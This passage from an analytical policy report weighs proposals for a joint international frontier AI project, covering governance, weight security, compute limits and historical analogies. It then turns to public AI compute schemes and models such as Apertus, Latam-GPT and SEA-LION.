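A single project could give whoever controls it more power than any AI company has now. Belfield describes a change from perhaps four frontier projects to one. If the single project's leaders misused the technology or made a bad mistake, no competitor could offer an alternative. Brundage accepts that a badly designed project could make things much worse.

Belfield replies that power over AI is already concentrated, because rising costs mean only a handful of companies can build frontier models. He also wants Congress and the courts to supervise the partnership, which would give the public more control than it has over a company. But he ranks a project run by one country as the most prone to misuse, and his own design probably leaves the final decisions to one government.

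The allies could object or leave. Their threat to leave would be strongest at the start, when the project needed Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. Once the United States had a finished model, a departing ally could slow work on the next one but couldn't take away the existing one.

Brundage proposes separating the place where the AI runs from the people who make decisions about it. The most serious decisions would need approval from more members. People chosen by lottery could make some other decisions, since they would have no company or government to favour. He points to CERN, where many countries govern one set of machines.

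CERN is an encouraging example but an easy case, because a country that loses a vote there loses little power. Governments would be much less willing to accept losing a vote about an AI system that could affect their security. Hausenloy and colleagues would give their proposed laboratory a legal monopoly, but they don't explain how members would vote or how they could remove its leaders.

### Leaks, delay and countries that stay out

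RAND, an American research institute, ranks the protection of model weights from level 1 to level 5. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached level 3, the level that should stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Only levels 4 and 5 protect against determined governments.

A government could guard one site better than companies guard several, but a thief who got in would find everyone's best work in one place. Brundage suggests dividing technical secrets among teams so that no one person could reveal them all, but admits that too much of this secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to trust the project. Strict security would also put off some researchers. Belfield describes government sites where staff work in cramped rooms without windows, leave their phones outside and answer questions about their finances and private lives.

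The project could also be slow. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many groups trying different approaches would probably speed up safety research, and they would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories instead of one. Ho and colleagues worry that a separate Safety Project would take researchers away from the companies where they can see new models being built, and suggest letting people hold posts in both. Supporters of a single project partly want slower progress in AI's abilities, but delays in safety research, or in uses such as medicine, would be a loss.

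Countries that stay out are the hardest problem for a ban. Members can refuse to sell them chips, but better training methods keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that better methods and cheaper chips together cut the cost of training a model to a given standard about tenfold every two years. If better methods alone cut the computation needed fivefold in that time, Hausenloy and colleagues would have to lower their limit from 10^24 to 2 × 10^23 operations to cover the same models two years later. That is about half of what BLOOM used, so the ban would soon reach ordinary university projects. They propose lowering the limit over time but don't say how far.

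Brundage expects outsiders to fall behind even without a ban, because the project would learn from researchers all over the world and publish only some of its methods. This is plausible for small countries, but China has many strong researchers and is building its own chip industry. Brundage thinks the project can't put off the question of Chinese membership for long.

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

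Some people call a government-led effort a "Manhattan Project for AI". The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War and cost about $2 billion. The Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969, cost about $25 billion. These figures are not adjusted for inflation. Each project took roughly 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year.

The same share of today's American GDP of about $32 trillion would be roughly $130 billion a year. That is more than twice what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026, but less than a fifth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest this year. The four companies' planned investment is more than 2% of American GDP, though part of it goes abroad and only some of it pays for frontier models.

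Belfield argues for sharing costs because of a forecast that frontier computing clusters will soon cost hundreds of billions of dollars, too much for almost any company. So far, investors have kept paying, so cost is a weaker reason for a joint AI project than it was for the atomic bomb or the Moon landing, which no company would have funded.

The American government was also the only customer for both programmes. It set the goal, could tell when the work was finished and didn't need to make a profit. AI companies sell to the public and to other businesses. Belfield estimates that buying out the leading ones would cost trillions of dollars, and he expects long legal fights if the government simply took them over. He therefore thinks a partnership must let the companies profit from frontier AI. But the project would then face some of the commercial pressure that its supporters want to escape.

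Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as proof that a large group can keep a secret, since the military hid its nature while about 130,000 people worked on it. The military did hide the project from the American public, and according to Belfield it was funded through a secret account that even the vice president and Congress didn't know about. But several spies passed information to the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most. Perhaps the most important of them was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship. An AI project would be more vulnerable to theft in one way, because a thief could run a model as soon as they had its weights, while the Soviet Union still had to build factories and a bomb.

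Apollo worked largely in public, which is closer to what Brundage proposes. He argues that a secret project would look like an attempt to win the AI race and would push rivals to speed up.

The Manhattan Project is also a warning to America's allies. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists, but the United States shut them out of decisions and refused to share the bomb with them after the war. Any ally joining Belfield's partnership would have good reason to demand a written right to the models before sending money or engineers.

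### A joint laboratory or an inspectorate

Some AI safety advocates think governments should first agree on red lines that no developer may cross. Governments would then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In the advocates' view, the world lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. They argue that the kind of laboratory governments might realistically fund would trail the companies and do little for safety. They think a pause combined with a merger of the leading companies would help more but is unrealistic.

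EFAI's budget is a small fraction of what CFG thought necessary, which supports their view of what governments will fund. Chatham House, a London policy institute, considers a CERN-like body for safety research credible. But it would depend on companies for access to the most capable models, and large firms could come to dominate it. The institute suggests that the IAEA, or the international bodies for aviation and climate science, may be better examples to follow.

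An AI inspectorate could not measure a model's abilities as directly as nuclear inspectors weigh uranium, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. Hausenloy and colleagues object that checks at that stage come too late. Inspectors could watch for large training runs instead, but better training methods would make that test less reliable. Ho and colleagues add that governments often fail to agree on how to check each other, as happened with the treaty against biological weapons. Rival countries would still give up less by joining an inspectorate than a joint laboratory, because each could keep its own models.

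Nuclear history gives some support to this view. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled or inspected all nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. Governments later accepted the more modest IAEA, which began work in 1957, 11 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In this case, the institution came before the main red line.

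Brundage replies that AI differs from nuclear technology because private companies developed it first and because the supply of chips has narrower bottlenecks. One Dutch company, ASML, makes a machine that every advanced chip factory needs. These bottlenecks would help an inspectorate as much as they would help governments enforce a joint project.

Governments could also combine a joint project with regulation and inspections. Belfield's plan starts with national rules, then adds an inspectorate, an agreement to restrict advanced chips, and finally the joint project. Brundage's first step is to make chips and data centres secure. This could include using chips that report their location, which could also help inspectors.

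### What governments did in 2026

No government appears to have adopted any of the four designs. EFAI is the most similar project that governments have announced, but its founders don't propose to limit private models or to put the most capable AI under shared control.

Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said one aim was to keep advanced models away from non-state actors.

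In September, at a second meeting in Washington, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold the next talks in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and didn't explain which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents.

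None of this comes close to building AI together. VOA reports that Trump doesn't want to share America's technological lead with China, and the experts it interviewed expected no talks on technological cooperation. McGuire thought the September agreement might already be close to the most the two countries' relations allow.

The two governments also differ on who should lead. China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Brundage and Belfield both want the United States to lead a joint project.

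On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying that the dialogue now existed. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Shared testing methods would help an inspectorate or a joint laboratory, but exchanging practices would not oblige either country to let the other examine its models.

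## Who benefits from public AI

Supporters of a joint international project want every country to share in what it builds. Existing public projects raise the same question of who benefits, on a smaller scale. Governments pay chip companies for machines, lend the machines to researchers, and sometimes give the finished models away. Companies and universities with their own GPUs can use those models immediately, but people who only want to ask a question in their own language need someone to run the model for them.

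### Who gets computing time

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London body that studies AI and society, compared public computing schemes in several countries in *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025). The study drew on policy documents, two roundtables and interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts in Canada, the EU, India, Britain and the United States. Several interviewees run the schemes, so the study is better evidence of how they work than of how they look to people who never received computing time. The Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for public AI, supported the research.

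| Type of scheme | Examples | Works well for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose public machines | EuroHPC, US Energy Department | scientific research | money spread thinly over different kinds of computing |
| Public machines for AI | AIRR, NAIRR | AI research, including safety | may strengthen the dominant chip companies |
| Networks of small data centres | Chinese cities, India's Open Cloud Compute | the domestic computing industry | nobody has tried it with very large national investments |
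| Subsidies for private cloud services | IndiaAI Mission | start-ups and smaller AI companies | may subsidise companies that already dominate |

Academic researchers are still the main users of many schemes, according to interviews reported by Davies and Vipra, who give no percentages. Newer schemes admit more companies. But the people who get computing time may be a narrower group than governments intended, because those who have used public computing facilities before know how to apply.

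Most researchers and start-ups need a few GPUs at short notice rather than a supercomputer, and help with software, networking and data storage. A grant of GPU-hours alone therefore favours universities that already employ engineers. Public agencies also need secure systems for confidential data. Large companies get public computing mainly where a government wants them to build a particular model, as in South Korea's competition and the EU's Grand Challenge.

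### What an open licence leaves out

The "public money, public AI" argument is that taxpayers have already paid for a publicly funded model and copying it costs almost nothing, so everyone should be free to use, study and change it. Many schemes are exploring conditions of this kind, most commonly requiring users to publish their results or adopt a particular licence.

Publishing only the weights meets part of this aim. Anyone with enough GPUs can run or fine-tune the model, but outsiders can't see the training text, how the developers chose it, or how they used people's feedback. Tan and colleagues point out that researchers must then judge the model from its answers and can't fully check the developers' claims about safety. Williams's study of the genome suggests that restrictions on data can also slow later research.

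Full openness does not make a model easy to use. Tan and colleagues compare a large open model to a free library with so many books that readers must hire a private guide to find one. A company with data centres and millions of customers could put a free public model into its products within days, while most schools could not run it at all. Public funding for inference could also help large companies, because lower running costs would leave more profit for whoever sells the applications.

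Nobody has measured how much large companies gain from public AI. Download figures suggest that public and nonprofit language models have few users of any kind. In January 2026, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had about 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 900,000 for Pythia, from the nonprofit group EleutherAI, and 170,000 for OLMo 3 7B. But an audio model from LAION, a nonprofit that trains on public supercomputers, had 14 million. Large companies probably gain more from public datasets, test sets and specialised tools like LAION's than from public general language models.

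Governments could ask for more in return for their support. Davies and Vipra suggest requiring users of public computers to publish their findings and share trained models, while still letting them sell products. Few schemes take equity or a share of profits, because most fund basic research. South Korea's planned frontier programme would take equity, which gives the public a return only if the companies succeed. Strict conditions could drive away the applicants a government wants. For example, a start-up whose only asset is its model would probably refuse a grant that required it to publish the weights.

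Tan and colleagues propose a lighter condition under which publicly funded developers give outside auditors access and keep old versions of their models for testing. A company could accept this without giving up its product. But someone has to enforce any condition, and BigScience could not enforce BLOOM's licence in court because it had no legal status.

Licences also don't cover payment to the people who wrote the training text. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, note that the Apertus team lets publishers opt out but doesn't seem likely to pay them, while commercial developers have started to buy some content. If public projects never pay, they may get worse text than their commercial rivals, and writers will get no share of the value they helped create.

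### Running the models for the public

Supercomputing centres rarely run chatbots for the public. CSCS, which supplied the computing for Apertus, offers inference only to approved projects. Its job is to serve researchers, who can wait in a queue, whereas a chatbot must answer at any hour.

The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit service, opened in September 2025, when Apertus was released, to fill this gap. Users type into a web page or connect their own software, and the service passes each request to one of several computing clusters. Sanders and Schneier list the donors of computing time as CSCS, the cloud companies Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Cudo, and national computing or AI bodies in Australia, Germany and Singapore. The service later added EuroLLM and Spain's ALIA models.

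Running Apertus for a few thousand people is fairly cheap. Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026), an account of the launch, describes three groups of eight GPUs in Zurich, with a target of serving 2,500 people at once. AWS provided about $124,000 in credits to run them for three months, which is about $500,000 a year, or $2.40 per GPU-hour. That rate is within the range of rental prices used earlier. At those prices, the 6 million GPU-hours of Apertus's main training run would cost $9 million to $18 million, so a year of hosting at this scale would cost 3–6% as much.

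AWS's *Building national foundation models* argues that inference costs far more than training, using ChatGPT as its example. This is true for a very popular service, but at the Zurich cost per user, hosting Apertus for a year would cost as much as its main training run only if roughly 45,000 to 90,000 people used it at once. The Zurich credits lasted much longer than planned. Public AI attributes this to efficient scheduling and a partial move to cheaper Intel processors, though lower demand than expected would have had the same effect.

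The published usage figures are small and hard to compare:

- **September 2025:** Public AI counted more than 15,000 users in the first week.
- **November 2025:** Volunteers recorded 1,534 active users across all models in meeting notes, published as Hugging Face's *meeting 2025-11-10* (2025), and called the number unreliable. One volunteer said that most people she had talked to didn't know about the service.
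- **June 2026:** The service had "thousands of active users daily", according to Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues, in *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel*. The four of them work for AWS, Intel and Public AI, and they give no exact number.

These figures suggest thousands of regular users, well under 1% of Switzerland's population even if all of them were Swiss. They leave out organisations that run Apertus themselves, such as the canton of Ticino. Staff at these organisations may account for much of the model's practical use.

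The service's income is also insecure. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) describes a mix of donated GPU time and advertising, with plans for paid tiers and long-term hopes for state funding. Its supporters in Switzerland have founded a cooperative to keep a national service going. Without steady public funding, the service may need to attract advertisers or paying customers, as commercial chatbots do.

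Current AI, a partnership founded at the Paris AI summit in 2025 that hopes to mobilise $2.5 billion over five years, built an experimental chatbot on the Apertus model in seven weeks, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*. The chatbot is good evidence that outsiders can build with Apertus, but weaker evidence of independent demand, because Public AI's founder, Joshua Tan, is also affiliated with Current AI.

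### What goes to suppliers

Nobody has published a good total for how much public AI money goes to chip and cloud companies. The share can be very high when a programme mainly buys computing. South Korea's planned frontier programme would spend 83% of its money on Nvidia GPUs.

Companies also contribute to public AI projects. The American NAIRR pilot combined $30 million of federal funding with $80 million in company contributions, according to Davies and Vipra. The companies may gain customers later in return, because researchers who write software for one company's platform have a reason to keep using it.

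Governments have some ways to bargain. A tender written only for AI chips leaves few possible suppliers, so buyers could specify broader needs. They could also:

- reserve part of a public machine for testing chips from smaller makers;
- require standard interfaces, so that users can move their software to another supplier;
- use competition law to make Nvidia give rivals fair access to CUDA, the software that many AI programs need to run on its chips.

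The US Energy Department has shown that the second idea can work. Its scientists wrote portable software and moved it through several generations of hardware. Such work takes skilled engineers, as OpenEuroLLM found when it prepared the same training software for AMD and Nvidia chips. Small countries buy too few chips to influence a supplier on their own, and even the EU has turned to American chipmakers through its letters of intent.

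### Subsidies and commercial services

Some governments would rather help people buy computing than own machines. India dropped a plan for a public cluster of 10,000 GPUs and now intends to spend about 45.7 billion rupees over five years, mostly on subsidies. Some Chinese cities give start-ups vouchers worth 40–50% of their computing costs. Subsidies let users choose the hardware that suits them, so the government doesn't have to guess what they will need. Britain's ARCHER2 supercomputer was built without GPUs and was soon poorly suited to AI research.

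Owning a machine isn't clearly more expensive than renting one, however. Building Isambard-AI and running it for five years costs about £300 million. If every chip ran continuously, it would provide about 240 million GPU-hours in that time, at roughly £1.26 ($1.70) each. At 80% use, each would cost about £1.57 ($2.10). Both figures fall within the $1.50–3.00 rental range, and the chips would still have some value after five years. At 50% use, though, each GPU-hour would cost about £2.52 ($3.40), which is above that range.

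Vouchers also leave out people who can't pay the rest of the bill. A start-up that needs 20,000 GPU-hours at $3 each would save $30,000 with a 50% voucher, but would still have to pay the other $30,000. Under Britain's Rapid Access route, it could get the same hours free if its application succeeded. Davies and Vipra also heard that some subsidies end up helping large domestic companies buy from large foreign ones.

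A stronger objection to public models is that commercial chatbots are better and often free. Sanders and Schneier cite an analysis in which people preferred the model with a 20% higher score on knowledge tests only 67% of the time. They infer that users might choose Apertus's answer over GPT-5's about a third of the time. This is a rough guess based on other models, and even if it is right, most people would usually be better off with the commercial model.

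Tan and colleagues reply that companies can withdraw free access, and that users often pay with their data. They also think more public investment is "very unlikely to hurt", which ignores what else the money could buy. They argue more persuasively that governments already buy AI services and could attach public-interest conditions to that spending. For an ordinary office task, a government can buy a commercial service and keep the option of switching. The case for public models is stronger where documents must stay private, or where companies serve a language badly.

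### Latam-GPT and SEA-LION

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) led the development of Latam-GPT and launched it on 10 February 2026. Its developers say that Spanish makes up only about 4% of the text used to train large models, and Portuguese about 2%. According to El Español's *Latam GPT se hace realidad* (2026), CENIA started from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and continued its pretraining on 300 billion tokens. That is a substantial addition, since a 10-trillion-token training set with these shares would contain 600 billion tokens of Spanish and Portuguese.

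The project cost about $550,000, most of it paid by the regional development bank CAF, according to Univision's *Latam-GPT*. The compute formula gives 1.3 × 10^23 operations for the extra training, about a fiftieth of Apertus 70B's total. At Apertus's speed, that would take about 115,000 GPU-hours and cost $170,000 to $340,000 at the usual rental prices. The budget is therefore plausible, and it shows how much cheaper it is to adapt a model than to train one from scratch.

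The partners gathered more than eight terabytes of data, some of it from private sources that had not been online. Luis Chiruzzo, an engineering professor in Uruguay who was not involved, told AP's *Chile launches open-source AI model designed for Latin America* (2026) that the model was an important milestone but would struggle to compete with larger companies. CENIA's director, Rodrigo Durán, said the model was more accurate on Latin American subjects, but he gave no test scores. Only later versions will support Indigenous languages, whose speakers commercial models serve worst.

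Most people can't use Latam-GPT directly, because CENIA released it as a base for other developers. Digevo, a Chilean company, plans customer-service bots that understand local slang. This is a sensible use, but the first to benefit will be companies and their customers.

Latam-GPT also depends on American companies. CENIA trained the first version on Amazon's cloud, and La Opinión's *Lanzan Latam-GPT* (2026) quotes an Amazon manager as saying the company's help cut training from 25 days to 9. In October, Microsoft agreed to give $250,000 in cloud credits until February 2027, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). The agreement does not specify the terms on which outsiders may use or change the model. Meta can also revoke Llama's licence, which is hard to reconcile with the project's aim of technological sovereignty. A planned supercomputer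 at Chile's University of Tarapacá could make the project less dependent on cloud companies. Univision puts the supercomputer's cost at about $5 million, while Rivero's *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (2026) puts it at $10 million.

AI Singapore started out more independently, training the first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023 on Amazon's cloud, using text with permissive licences. Sanders and Schneier report that later versions are mostly fine-tuned from models by Google and Alibaba, which don't disclose their training data. The change gave AI Singapore stronger models, but it can no longer trace what went into them. Its use of Apertus could restore some of that ability.

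SEA-LION's developers also helped build SEA-HELM, a set of tests in Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. The tests may be as valuable as the models, because governments can use them to compare commercial and open models before choosing one. There is little public evidence of how many people use SEA-LION.

Countries without large computers can follow either example by adapting an open model on rented machines, join a partnership such as Latam-GPT, or ask Public AI to host a model for them. Tan told Sanders and Schneier that most countries have neither the capacity nor the interest to train their own large model. A country that can't afford a training run can still collect text and write tests in its own languages, and both remain useful when a better model comes out.

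### Who makes the decisions

Scientists, civil servants and companies make most of the decisions in public AI. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI projects with resources that communities manage together. He uses the work of Elinor Ostrom, a Nobel prize-winning political scientist who studied shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She found that the ones that lasted tended to have eight features:

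1. clear limits on the resource and on who may use it;
2. rules that suit local conditions and match what people take with what they contribute;
3. a say for users in changing the rules;
4. monitors who answer to the users;
5. penalties that grow with the seriousness of the offence;
6. quick, cheap ways to settle disputes;
7. government respect for the users' right to organise;
8. several layers of organisation, for large systems.

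When one team uses an hour of GPU time, nobody else can use that hour. Copying a model's weights leaves no less for others, but somebody has to keep hosting, documenting and updating them.

BigScience came closest to the third feature, because its members made decisions by consensus. It had no penalties and no organisation that could maintain BLOOM afterwards. Apertus has stable institutions but gives users little control. Sanders and Schneier report that the Swiss team chose to work independently of political institutions and did not want politicians to share in its decisions. The team consulted Swiss residents on its charter only after writing it, but plans a more democratic process for future versions.

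The Apertus team has good reason to be independent of ministers, who might shape the model's answers on political questions if they could direct its training. Apertus poses less danger of concentrated power than a single international project would, because anyone can copy and change it. But citizens who rely on Apertus through a public office have less say over it than they usually have over a public water company.

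Users have little formal power over public computers either. At EuroHPC, for example, individual researchers aren't members and can only apply for time. Davies and Vipra recommend independent advisory bodies that include academics, civil society groups and smaller companies, and a waiting period before officials can take jobs in the industry. South Korea gave ordinary users more influence, since its user panels probably decided which team it dropped in August 2026, but the ministry set the goals and the scoring.

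Garrido-Merchán names three recurring problems for shared AI projects. Some developers call a model open while restricting its use, a few companies and states control most of the computing, and many people use a shared resource without helping maintain it. Earlier research summarised by Linåker and colleagues found that people who download open models mostly ask for documentation, support or wider access, and seldom help improve the model.

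Public AI has tried to make contributing easier. By November 2025, users had rated about 2,800 answers, according to the meeting notes on Hugging Face. Its developers had also built a button that lets users donate a conversation to a public dataset and choose how much personal information to share. The button was still a demonstration, and students were working on a version for everyday use.
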